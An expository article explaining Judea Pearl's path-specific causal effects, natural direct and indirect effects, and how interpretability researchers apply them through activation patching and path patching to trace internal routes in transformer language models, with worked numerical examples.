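# Pearl's path-specific effect and its use for explaining deep network behaviour

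## Causal models and neural networks as graphs of functions

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's influence on an outcome that travels along chosen routes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined it in 2001 for causal models, which describe how variables such as a treatment, a side effect and a recovery depend on one another. Since 2022, researchers studying the inner workings of neural networks have computed a version of it in trained language models to find which internal routes produce a given behaviour. In both settings, a cause often affects its outcome by several routes at once. An ordinary experiment measures their combined effect, but the investigator wants to know how much of that effect came through particular routes.

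The usual example comes from Germund Hesslow (1976), and Pearl retells it in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis (blood clots), but it also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis. So the pill raises the risk by one route and lowers it by another. A trial that compares women with and without the pill measures the net effect, which depends on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant. Pearl wants to isolate the first route because it is a stable biological relationship. It does not change with marital status or other factors that affect pregnancy, so a finding about it carries over from one population to another.

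### Causal models

A causal model has a set of variables and one function for each, which computes the variable's value from other variables and from background factors. For the pill, let X be 1 if a woman takes it and 0 if she does not, let Z be 1 if she becomes pregnant, and let Y be her risk of thrombosis. The model is then

z = f_Z(x, u_Z) and y = f_Y(x, z, u_Y).

A function's input variables are the parents of the variable it computes. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph, here X → Z, Z → Y and X → Y. The graph is acyclic, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. Pearl (2009), in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, points out that the real assumptions lie in the missing arrows. Including an arrow allows for a direct influence of any size, including none, while leaving an arrow out means assuming there is no direct influence.

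The background factors, written together as u, represent everything the model does not explain, such as a woman's fertility or her genes. Once u has a value, the functions determine every other variable. Pearl therefore treats an individual as a value of u and a population as a probability distribution P(u) over such values, which is the model's only source of randomness.

The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. This differs from selecting women who happen to take the pill, who may be younger or healthier than those who do not. The intervention removes any influence of age or health on X, because X no longer depends on anything. The definition relies on Pearl's explicit assumption that changing one function leaves the others the same. The symbol Y_x(u) denotes the value of Y for individual u in the altered model,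 which here is the risk this woman would have if X were x.

Pearl measures a change in X from a reference value, x*, which is 0 for the pill. The total effect for one individual is Y_x(u) − Y_x*(u), and the total effect in a population is the average of that difference over P(u). The total effect includes every route from X to Y. One of those routes runs through Z, so Z is a mediator, a variable on a route between cause and outcome.

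The total effect can hide a direct effect, as a made-up example shows. Let u_Z be 1 for a woman who would become pregnant without the pill and 0 for one who would not, let the pill prevent every pregnancy, and let the risk score be y = 2x + 5z + u_Y. The total effect of the pill is 2 for a woman with u_Z = 0 and 2 − 5 = −3 for a woman with u_Z = 1. If four women in ten belong to the second group, the average is exactly zero. A large and perfectly run trial would then find no average effect on thrombosis, even though the pill directly adds 2 to the risk score of every woman who takes it. In this model, the coefficients give the contribution of each route because the equation for y is a sum. In his 2001 paper, Pearl sought a definition that still works when the function is not a sum and has no such coefficients.

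### A transformer as a causal graph

A neural network that has finished training is a fixed calculation. Text goes in, numbers come out, and every number in between is a function of numbers that came before it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, draw the obvious conclusion: the graph of the computation is a causal graph, and one can intervene on it in Pearl's sense. (They are careful to add that this says nothing about whether a network has learned any causal model of the world. The claim is only about the network's own machinery.)

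Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates one layer at a time. The vector at one token position, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. Any value the network computes while processing the text is called an activation.

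Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, and outputs a weighted sum of vectors derived from the streams at those positions. An MLP works on one position at a time and consists of two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them.

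What matters most for the study of paths is how these outputs enter the stream. A component adds its output to the vector that was already there, and the old vector carries on past the component unchanged. That bypass is a skip connection. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the stream after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

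where Attn_ℓ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and h′_ℓ is the stream after they have made their addition. Apply this equation layer after layer, and the final stream turns out to be the first vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs in the network. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector, which makes the last step to the output slightly less tidy than a sum.

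Skip connections also multiply the routes, because a path can go through each attention block and each MLP or skip it. GPT-2 Medium, a small model, has 24 layers and therefore 48 such blocks, which gives 2^48 (about 280 trillion) routes from the first vector to the last. Counting the heads within a block separately, or including moves between token positions, would give even more. None of these routes forms a cycle. Each layer takes its input only from earlier layers, and a mask in the attention heads keeps each position from using later ones.

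One last matrix turns the final stream into logits, a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Researchers often reduce this output to a single number, the logit difference between two candidate tokens. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so raising all the logits equally doesn't change it.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, give an example with two prompts. Both begin with Matthew and Robert having fun at the school. Prompt A continues "Robert gave a ring to", and the sensible next word is "Matthew". Prompt B continues "Matthew gave a ring to", and the sensible next word is "Robert". GPT-2 Medium ranked the right name above the wrong one on all 1,000 examples of this kind that Merullo and colleagues tried, so the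 logit of "Matthew" minus the logit of "Robert" should be positive on A and negative on B.

In causal terms, X is the prompt, Y is the logit difference, and the activations on the paths between them are mediators. The total effect of changing the prompt from B to A is the logit difference on A minus the logit difference on B, which takes two runs of the model to compute.

A node in the graph can be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer, and a coarse graph merges paths that a finer one would keep separate. Merullo and colleagues use heads, while McGrath and colleagues use layers, though they acknowledge that this is probably too coarse and that the right unit is still unclear.

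### Known functions and no background factors

An epidemiologist can only estimate f_Y, whereas a researcher studying a neural network has the exact function. McGrath and colleagues describe the situation as nearly the reverse of ordinary causal analysis. Researchers know the model "with complete certainty", down to the single parameter, can read every variable at once, and can run as many interventions as they like. They can also run the same input with and without a change, while the patients Pearl considers can rarely be observed both with and without treatment. Pearl's assumption that an intervention leaves the other functions unchanged holds by construction, since overwriting an activation does not alter the weights of later layers. The remaining difficulty is that the network has an enormous number of parameters, and hardly any of them has an obvious meaning.

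A network with fixed weights and no sampling is also peculiar in having no background factors u. McGrath and colleagues use u for the prompt, because the causes they study are internal activations and the prompt is the setting in which they change those activations. When the cause is itself a change of prompt, the prompt is X and u has nothing to represent. Y_x(u) then becomes Y_x, and the effect for any one pair of prompts requires no averaging.

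The softmax probabilities are a deterministic function of the prompt. If a model gives "Matthew" a probability of 0.7, it will give 0.7 again whenever it runs on the same prompt. Chance comes in only if a program then draws a token from the probabilities. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes this division explicit. Its method adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest total, which reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. These random numbers are a proper u, and once they are fixed, the whole text follows without any further chance.

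*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) builds a similar causal model, with a noise variable for the state of the sampler at each token. The method in *Gumbel Machine* (2026) stores the noise from one text and reuses it after the input is changed, which holds u fixed while X changes. Explaining a particular sampled text requires a model of this kind, which adds an assumption. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, two descriptions of the sampler can agree about the outcome of every possible intervention and still disagree about what this particular text would have been. Studies that measure logits avoid this problem because logits are computed before sampling, but networks with noise inside the calculation, such as diffusion models, need extra nodes for that noise.

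### Patching one component

The basic experiment on this graph is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some activations during a run with activations stored from a run on a different input. (The literature has several other names for it, among them causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.)

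With the two prompts above, we first run the model on prompt A and store one attention head's output, h_A. We then run the model on prompt B and note the logit difference. Finally, we run it on B again, but replace the head's output, h_B, with h_A and let everything after it proceed as usual. In Pearl's notation, this last run is the intervention do(H = h_A) in a model where X is B. If the logit difference moves from "Robert" towards "Matthew", the head's output carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

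Lincroft and colleagues use the same three runs to teach the method to beginners, with one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum. Their patch changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that results are sensitive to details such as how an effect is measured. It compares the probability of the right answer, the logit difference, and a distance between whole output distributions.

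A patch of this kind changes a node, and a node in a transformer has many outgoing arrows. The new vector enters the residual stream, and part of the change follows the skip connections straight to the logits. But every later MLP at that position also takes the altered stream as input, as do later attention heads, including those at subsequent positions. These components add their changed outputs to the stream, which alters the inputs of the components after them. The final logit difference includes all of these effects. Merullo and colleagues say they go beyond activation patching because it cannot show whether an important head acts on the logits directly or only through a later component.

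If patching a head changes the logit difference by 3, the head may have contributed all 3 directly, or it may have contributed 1 and caused a later head to add 2. If the patch leaves the logit difference unchanged, the head could still have contributed 3 directly while a later head's response contributed −3, just as the pill's two routes cancelled in the invented trial.

Something close to that last case happens in real models. McGrath and colleagues gave a language model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the logit of the top answer fell by less than the layer's own contribution to it, even though later layers also lost their normal input. After they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer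 often increased its contribution, and late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the loss. The experiment covers one model and one kind of task, and it treats whole layers as units, but it shows that a small patching effect does not prove that a component does little.

Separating the contributions requires changing the value sent along one arrow out of a component while keeping the values on its other arrows fixed. This is easy for the direct path from the component to the logits. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes a method that leaves the component unchanged during the run, then replaces its old output with the new one in the residual stream just before the final normalisation. Every later component has already received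 its input by then, so the change affects only the logits.

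## Pearl's definition of the effect carried by chosen paths

The old way to measure a direct effect is to hold the mediator constant and vary the cause. Suppose an experimenter could fix every woman's pregnancy status Z at the same value and then compare women who take the pill with women who do not. The pill could no longer affect thrombosis through pregnancy, because the intervention replaces f_Z with a constant. Any remaining difference in thrombosis would have to come through the arrow X → Y.

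No experiment of this kind isolates the indirect effect. The experimenter would have to stop the pill from acting on thrombosis directly, but there is no variable on the arrow X → Y to hold constant. Holding Z constant blocks the indirect path instead, and holding X constant leaves no change to transmit. Subtracting the direct effect from the total doesn't isolate the indirect effect either. If the pill's direct effect is larger in pregnant women, it depends on the value at which the experimenter holds Z, and so does the remainder. In a 2000 book, Pearl treated the indirect effect as a concept without operational meaning. In a 2001 paper, he gave it one and extended the idea to any set of paths that can be specified by choosing arrows.

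### Controlled and natural effects

Pearl's main example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, and aspirin may act on the disease or change how well the drug works. Let X be the drug, Z the amount of aspirin and Y recovery. Y(x, z) is one patient's outcome when an experimenter sets X to x and Z to z, and Z_x is the amount of aspirin the patient takes when the experimenter sets only X, to x. Both depend on the patient's background factors u, which the formulas below omit.

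The controlled direct effect compares treatment with no treatment at a fixed amount of aspirin:

CDE_z(x, x*) = Y(x, z) − Y(x*, z).

There is one such effect for every value of z. A doctor who plans to give all patients the same dose of aspirin needs the effect at that dose. Pearl calls this reading prescriptive, because somebody has to choose z. In what he calls the descriptive reading, nobody chooses it. Each patient keeps the amount of aspirin he would take without the drug, and the result is the natural direct effect:

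NDE(x, x*) = Y(x, Z_x*) − Y_x*.

The idea comes from an earlier paper, *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), in which the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland called it the pure direct effect. They described it as the effect a treatment would have if something blocked its influence on the mediator. Robins and Richardson write in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (2010) that Pearl adopted the definition and changed the name. Pearl also credits the earlier work, and says that it covered nonlinear models but did not deal with paths.

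A manufacturer who has found a way to remove the headaches would want to know whether the drug will still work. The controlled effect doesn't measure this, because it describes a population in which everyone takes the same amount of aspirin. Real patients would still take different amounts for reasons unrelated to the drug, and those reasons might also affect how well the drug works on them. The average natural direct effect accounts for this by letting each patient keep his own value of Z_x*. The average value of the mediator is not enough to compute this effect. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger notes in *Path-Specific Effects* that two populations with the same average can have different direct effects.

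The natural indirect effect reverses the roles. We withhold the drug, but give the patient as much aspirin as he would have taken had he been on it:

NIE(x, x*) = Y(x*, Z_x) − Y_x*.

This avoids the problem of the bare arrow. X stays at its reference value, so the direct route behaves as it would without the drug, while the mediator takes the value it would have if the patient had taken the drug. The investigator doesn't need to know how the direct route works. Weinberger points out that, in the pill example, one can define the effect through pregnancy without knowing about the blood chemical by which the pill promotes clotting. He assumes, however, that no unlisted factor on the direct route also influences the mediator.

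The indirect effect has no controlled version because, as Pearl (2014) explains in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, setting a variable to a constant cannot disable a direct arrow. The natural direct and indirect effects both combine values from two situations. The term Y(x, Z_x*) is the outcome when the treatment is x but the mediator has the value it would have under x*, which would require a patient to be both on the drug and off it at the same time.

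### Two paths that work only together

Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he takes the drug, and for whom the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. We can write this as

Z = X and Y = X × Z,

with 1 for taking the drug, taking aspirin or recovering, and 0 otherwise. The reference value is x* = 0 and the new value is x = 1. The patient recovers only if he has both drug and aspirin, so Y(1, 1) = 1 and the other three combinations give 0.

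| Effect of moving from x* = 0 to x = 1 | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y_x − Y_x* | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Controlled direct effect, no aspirin | Y(x, 0) − Y(x*, 0) | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Controlled direct effect, aspirin | Y(x, 1) − Y(x*, 1) | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Natural direct effect | Y(x, Z_x*) − Y_x* | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Natural indirect effect | Y(x*, Z_x) − Y_x* | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The natural direct effect is zero because the patient takes no aspirin when he is off the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The natural indirect effect is zero because aspirin does nothing without the drug. The total effect is still 1, and all of it is interaction, the part of an effect that appears only when both routes change together.

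So the total effect is not, in general, the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects. To find the correct relation, take the total effect and insert the term Y(x*, Z_x) twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign:

TE(x, x*) = [Y_x − Y(x*, Z_x)] + [Y(x*, Z_x) − Y_x*].

The right-hand bracket is the natural indirect effect. In the left-hand bracket, the mediator has the value Z_x in both terms and only the cause differs, so this is a direct effect of some kind. But its starting point is a patient who is already on the drug. For the reverse change, from x to x*, the natural direct effect is

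NDE(x*, x) = Y(x*, Z_x) − Y_x,

which is the left-hand bracket with its sign changed. Substituting it gives what Pearl states as his Theorem 3:

TE(x, x*) = NIE(x, x*) − NDE(x*, x).

For the aspirin patient, removing the drug but keeping the aspirin changes the outcome from 1 to 0, so the reverse direct effect is −1. The theorem then gives the correct total effect, 0 − (−1) = 1. Inserting Y(x, Z_x*) instead of Y(x*, Z_x) gives the companion formula, TE(x, x*) = NDE(x, x*) − NIE(x*, x).

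In a linear model, the minus sign turns into a plus. Let z = ax + u_Z and y = cx + bz + u_Y. The natural direct effect of moving from x* to x is c(x − x*), whatever the value of the mediator, and the effect of moving back is c(x* − x), which has the same size and the opposite sign. The natural indirect effect is ab(x − x*). The theorem therefore becomes

TE(x, x*) = ab(x − x*) + c(x − x*) = NIE(x, x*) + NDE(x, x*).

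The invented pill model behaves in this way. The result holds even without full linearity, as long as y is the sum of one term that depends on x and another that depends on z, because then neither route changes what the other contributes.

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, trace this decomposition to the 1992 paper and name each piece. The total effect is the pure direct effect plus the total indirect effect. The total indirect effect, Y_x − Y(x, Z_x*), is how much the outcome falls when the cause stays at x and only the mediator returns to its value under x*. It equals −NIE(x*, x), and for the aspirin patient it is 1. Some writers call this quantity the natural indirect effect, so that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect. Pearl objects in his 2014 article that the two effects then describe changes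 in opposite directions, which makes them hard to compare.

How far apart the two indirect effects can lie is clear from an example in the same article. Pearl invents data for a school programme (X) that encourages homework (Z) and helps students pass an exam (Y). Without the programme, 40 per cent of students do a lot of homework, and with it 75 per cent do. The pass rates are:

| | Little homework | Much homework |
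|---|---|---|
| No programme | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Programme | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If no hidden factor affects both homework and exam results, the programme raises the overall pass rate from 0.24 to 0.70, a total effect of 0.46. The natural direct effect is the change in the pass rate when the programme is introduced but homework stays as common as it was without it: 0.6 × (0.40 − 0.20) + 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.32. The natural indirect effect is the change when the programme is withheld but the share of students who do a lot of homework rises by 35 percentage points, as it would with the programme: 0.35 × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.035.

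A school that only persuaded its students to do the extra homework would thus get less than 8 per cent of the gain. A school that ran the programme but kept homework at its old level would lose 0.46 − 0.32 = 0.14, or 30 per cent of the gain. Pearl describes the smaller figure as the part of the gain that mediation is sufficient to explain, and the larger as the part for which it is necessary. The smaller figure is relevant to an administrator who wants a cheap substitute for the programme, and the larger to one who is thinking of cutting homework.

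### The general definition

With several mediators, there can be several indirect paths, which the terms "direct" and "indirect" don't distinguish. Pearl's example has four variables and five arrows: X → Z, X → W, Z → W, Z → Y and W → Y. Three paths lead from X to Y: X → Z → Y, X → W → Y and X → Z → W → Y. We can't isolate the effect along the last path by holding Z or W constant, because the change has to pass through both.

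Intervening on Z doesn't work either. Take the functions

z = x, w = z + x and y = z × w,

and let x* = 1 and x = 2. (The functions and numbers are made up for illustration, since Pearl leaves his general.) With X at 1, we get z = 1, w = 2 and y = 2. If we now set Z to 2 and leave X at 1, W becomes 3 and Y becomes 2 × 3 = 6. But part of that change went straight from Z to Y, along an arrow that is not on the chosen path. Activation patching has the same defect.

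Pearl's solution, his Definition 8, is to change what each function receives. It takes four steps.

1. Choose an edge subgraph g, which is a set of arrows from the causal graph. The paths it selects are those that use only its arrows.
2. For each variable, split the parents into those whose arrow into the variable belongs to g and those whose arrow does not.
3. Compute the whole model with X at x*. In each function, replace every excluded parent with the value it has in that calculation.
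4. In the modified model, move X from x* to x and take the total effect on Y.

If f_i is the original function for a variable, the modified function is

f_i(pa_i(g), pa_i*(ḡ), u),

where pa_i(g) stands for the current values of the selected parents and pa_i*(ḡ) for the excluded parents' values under x*. The function itself is the same as before, as are the background factors.

In the example, g consists of X → Z, Z → W and W → Y. It leaves out X → W, so the function for W receives 1 in place of x. It also leaves out Z → Y, so the function for Y receives 1 in place of z. The table shows the calculation for each variable.

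| Variable | Original function | Value at X = 1 | Value at X = 2 | Modified function | Modified value at X = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | x | 1 | 2 | x | 2 |
| W | z + x | 2 | 4 | z + 1 | 3 |
| Y | z × w | 2 | 8 | 1 × w | 3 |

The modified outcome is 3. To get an effect, we subtract the modified model's outcome at X = 1, which is 2, the same as in the original model. The two models always agree when X is at x*, because the selected parents then take their values under x* and the excluded parents already have theirs, so every function receives its usual inputs. The path-specific effect is therefore 3 − 2 = 1, while the total effect is 8 − 2 = 6.

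This calculation uses two values of Z at once. W receives z = 2, as if X had changed, and Y receives z = 1, as if X had not changed. Anyone who knows the functions can still compute the effect, but Pearl remarks that it cannot be estimated from population data, even if the background factors of different variables are independent.

The definition covers all the effects above except the controlled one. In the three-variable graph of the aspirin example, selecting only X → Y keeps the mediator at its value under x*, which gives the natural direct effect. If we select X → Z and Z → Y but leave out X → Y, the function for Y takes x* from the cause and Z_x from the mediator, which gives the natural indirect effect. If g contains every arrow, the model is unchanged and the result is the total effect.

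Choosing arrows is slightly less flexible than choosing paths. Suppose A and B both have arrows into C, and C has arrows to D and E. An investigator may want only the paths A → C → D and B → C → E. Those paths use all four arrows, which also form A → C → E and B → C → D, so no edge subgraph contains only the two desired paths. *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014) describes a more general operation, the path intervention, which treats the source as having a certain value along only one outgoing path.

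### What the number means

On Weinberger's account, a path-specific effect is how much a particular change in the cause would alter the outcome if the chosen path transmitted that change and the other paths did not. An effect of 1 out of 6 should not be read as one sixth of the influence flowing down the chosen path. Weinberger argues that talk of decomposing the total effect is misleading whenever there is interaction. In the case of the aspirin patient, for example, each route's own effect is zero, so the separate effects cannot add up to the total.

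Specifying a particular change matters because the drug has no single direct effect on the aspirin patient. The effect is 0 at one aspirin dose and 1 at another. If we ask what happens when he starts taking the drug and his aspirin intake does not respond, the dose is fixed at whatever he took before. The reverse change can have a different effect because it starts from a different value of the mediator. A woman who does not take the pill may ask what it would do to her if her chance of pregnancy did not change, while a woman who already takes it may ask what stopping would do if that chance stayed low. Weinberger calls these the sufficient and the necessary direct effect.

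Weinberger's opponents were philosophers who understood causes as events that raise the probability of their effects. One of them, Ellery Eells, granted that the pill would have a different total effect in women whose chance of pregnancy it did not influence, but denied that this told us anything about women in whom both routes operate, because those are different women with different background factors. Nancy Cartwright thought that separate routes do matter, but that we can tell them apart only if we know in which particular women the pill prevented pregnancy.

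Weinberger replies that both were comparing groups of people, whereas the definition compares one person with herself. In calculating the natural direct effect, a woman's own f_Z and u_Z determine her pregnancy status. The only unusual thing is that f_Z receives x* while f_Y receives x. Because the same functions generate her total effect, the result is about her and not some other population. I find no gap in this as a reply to Eells, though it assumes that the functions exist and that each would respond to its inputs separately.

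### Switching a path off

To answer whether such a situation could arise, Pearl gives examples from law and business. In a 1996 discrimination case, an American appeals court wrote that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same". Let X be gender, Z an applicant's qualifications and Y the hiring decision. Gender may affect qualifications, for instance through unequal schooling, and qualifications affect hiring, but the employer is not being judged for that indirect effect. Pearl takes the court's test to be a direct translation of the natural direct effect, in which gender changes but the applicant keeps the qualifications they have under the original gender.

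Suppose a law forbids employers to ask about gender, and nothing else in the application reveals it. The law removes gender from the inputs to the hiring decision without setting any variable to a constant, and applicants' qualifications still depend on their gender. Any remaining gap between men and women must come through qualifications, so Pearl proposes the natural indirect effect, computed from data gathered before the law, as a prediction of that gap. With men as the reference, this prediction assumes that an employer who can't see gender will judge everyone as he used to judge men. Pearl's 2014 article adds the alternative policy of equalising education, which would act on the path through qualifications. A government that can afford only one of these policies would like to know beforehand which will reduce the gap more.

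Pearl illustrates natural direct and indirect effects with a firm and its competitor. If the firm conceals a decision, the competitor does not react to it, and the decision's consequences correspond to the natural direct effect. If the firm bluffs, the competitor reacts to a decision the firm has not carried out, and the consequences correspond to the natural indirect effect.

In all these cases somebody changes which information reaches which mechanism, and Pearl sums up his definition as switching paths instead of fixing variables. He suggests that controlling a mechanism's inputs may be more fundamental to causation than controlling its output. Unlike do(Z = z), Definition 8 keeps every function and replaces only some of its inputs.

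Robins and Richardson accept the examples but describe them differently, and their later paper with Shpitser illustrates the point with smoking. Let X be smoking, Z high blood pressure and Y a heart attack. The natural direct effect of smoking requires people who smoke but have the blood pressure of non-smokers. As in Pearl's stories, one could imagine a new product, here a nicotine-free cigarette, assuming that nicotine affects the heart only by raising blood pressure and that the other toxins do not affect blood pressure. Robins and colleagues observe that the manufacturer in this story alters part of the cause and does not intervene on blood pressure.

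They therefore draw a larger graph that splits smoking into two variables, nicotine N and everything else O. Only N has an arrow to blood pressure, and only O has a direct arrow to heart attacks. In ordinary cigarettes, N and O always occur together. Under the stated assumptions, the puzzling quantity Y(1, Z_0) equals the outcome under the ordinary intervention do(N = 0, O = 1), which a trial can check once nicotine-free cigarettes exist.

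Pearl considered adding variables of this kind in 2001, and thought it an unnatural way of modelling that his definition made unnecessary. He is right that Definition 8 can be stated using only the original graph. But the larger graph makes the assumptions explicit, and Robins and Richardson add that trying to draw one can reveal that the required intervention is far-fetched. If the attempt succeeds, the cause has a separate part for each route, and an experimenter can give one part the new value and the other the reference value.

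## Path patching: giving every path its own copy of the input

Smoking happens to be separable into nicotine and everything else. A neural network's input doesn't need to be separable, because it is data that a researcher can copy. The researcher can feed the original into some paths and a different input into others, then compute the result. Path patching is the general form of this idea. Researchers developed it between 2020 and 2023, starting with single components, then moving to single connections and finally to whole paths.

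### Single components as mediators

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied Pearl's natural effects to language models. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". "He" had a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. They report effects as proportional changes because the ratio varies so much between prompts. The total effect of this change is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

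The mediator in these experiments is a neuron or an attention head. For a neuron, the natural direct effect is the change in the model's output when "man" replaces "nurse" in the prompt but the neuron keeps its value for "nurse". The natural indirect effect is the change when the prompt keeps "nurse" but the neuron takes its value for "man", which is activation patching of one neuron. The neuron experiments used 2,873 prompts, made from 17 templates and 169 professions.

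To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues took sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They overwrote a head's attention weights and left the rest of its calculation alone. In GPT-2 small, changing ten well-chosen heads had as large an indirect effect as changing all 144, and many of the other 134 reduced the effect. The total effect was also close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects. Vig and colleagues call this surprising in a nonlinear model, and the example of the aspirin patient shows that the total need not be close to the sum.

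These effects distinguish paths only by whether they pass through the mediator, so a head's direct contribution to the logits is still mixed with the responses of later components. Separating the two requires distinguishing among the paths that leave the head.

### From one head to another

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching for this purpose. The paper studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, on sentences like the one about Matthew and Robert. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". This sentence is the original input, x_r. The counterfactual input, x_c, is the same sentence with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John.

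The method needs a sender, which is one attention head h, and a set of receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream if the question is how h affects the logits. A head's query and key inputs determine its attention weights, and its value input determines the vectors it averages. The procedure runs the model four times.

1. Run it on x_c and store every activation.
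2. Run it on x_r and store every activation.
3. Run it on x_r again, but replace the output of h with its stored value from x_c. Freeze every other head at its stored value from x_r. Let the MLPs and layer normalisations recompute from the altered stream, and save the values that arrive at the receivers.
4. Run it on x_r once more with no head frozen and h back to normal, but overwrite each receiver with its saved value. Recompute everything after the receivers as usual, and compare the logit difference with the one from the second run.

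Freezing the heads in the third run keeps their outputs fixed when h changes, so the change can reach a receiver only through skip connections and MLPs. With a single receiver, the procedure therefore feeds x_c into every path that runs from the input to h by any route, from h to the receiver without passing through another head, and from the receiver to the logits by any route. With several receivers, the fourth run overwrites all their inputs, so a change in an earlier receiving head cannot alter the overwritten input of a later one.

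The choice to allow MLPs between sender and receiver affects what "direct" means. If a researcher swaps a head's output just before the final normalisation, no later MLP can respond. In the procedure of Wang and colleagues, the later MLPs do respond, and their response counts as part of the head's direct effect on the logits. According to *How To Do Patching Fast*, a post that compares patching methods, Wang and colleagues expected heads to perform most of the task because it only requires moving information. Merullo and colleagues made the same choice for GPT-2 Medium. The choice would be less suitable for a task that depends on calculations inside the MLPs.

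### One input for each path

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths through any acyclic graph. A hypothesis in their sense divides all paths from input to output into important and unimportant ones. Their example is a network with two layers, f0 and f1, and a skip connection around each:

A(x) = f0(x) + x and G(x) = f1(A(x)) + A(x).

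Suppose both layers matter, but a researcher suspects that f1 does not use what f0 adds to the residual stream. This can happen in a transformer if f0 writes to one subspace of the stream and f1 is an attention layer that reads from another. The hypothesis concerns only the path x → f0 → A → f1 → Y, where Y is the output. Changing the output of f0 would not test it, because f0 also affects Y through the skip connection around f1.

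The solution is an operation called Treeify. It copies any node whose output goes to more than one place, together with everything upstream of that node, so that each consumer has its own copy. It repeats this until no node has more than one consumer. Here, A feeds both f1 and Y, so each of them gets its own copy of A. Inside each copy of A, the input x feeds both f0 and the addition, so Treeify copies x again. Whatever the order of copying, the result is a tree with one f1, two copies of f0 and four copies of x. Each copy of x starts exactly one path.

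In algebra, this amounts to writing out the formula for the network in full and giving each x its own number:

G_T(x0, x1, x2, x3) = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0.

If all four copies are equal, G_T gives the same output as G, so the tree is only another way of writing the network. Path patching tests a hypothesis by setting each x_i to x_r if its path is important under the hypothesis, and to x_c otherwise. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues identify the result, G_H(x_r, x_c), as a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

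To see this with numbers, let f0(a) = 2a and f1(a) = a², and let x_r = 1 and x_c = 2. (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues leave the functions general.)

| Copies set to x_c | Path that receives x_c | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | (2 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 12 |
| x3 | x → f0 → A → f1 → Y | (4 + 1)² + 2 + 1 | 28 |
| x2 | x → A → f1 → Y | (2 + 2)² + 2 + 1 | 19 |
| x1 | x → f0 → A → Y | (2 + 1)² + 4 + 1 | 14 |
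| x0 | x → A → Y | (2 + 1)² + 2 + 2 | 13 |
| All four | All four | (4 + 2)² + 4 + 2 | 42 |

If the hypothesis about f1 were right, changing x3 would leave the output at 12. The output rises to 28, so the hypothesis is false for these two inputs. In that calculation, f0 has the value 4 where it feeds f1 and 2 where it feeds Y, a combination that no ordinary run of the network produces.

Activation patching corresponds to changing every path through a node. Replacing the output of f0 changes both x3 and x1 and gives 25 + 4 + 1 = 30. Replacing the output of f1 changes both x3 and x2 and gives 36 + 2 + 1 = 39. The four single-path changes add up to 26, not the full change of 30, because squaring makes the effects of x3 and x2 depend on each other.

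Vig and colleagues change a component that may matter and look for a large effect, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues change everything that is unimportant under their hypothesis and predict no effect. They measure how far this prediction fails by averaging the error over many pairs of inputs.

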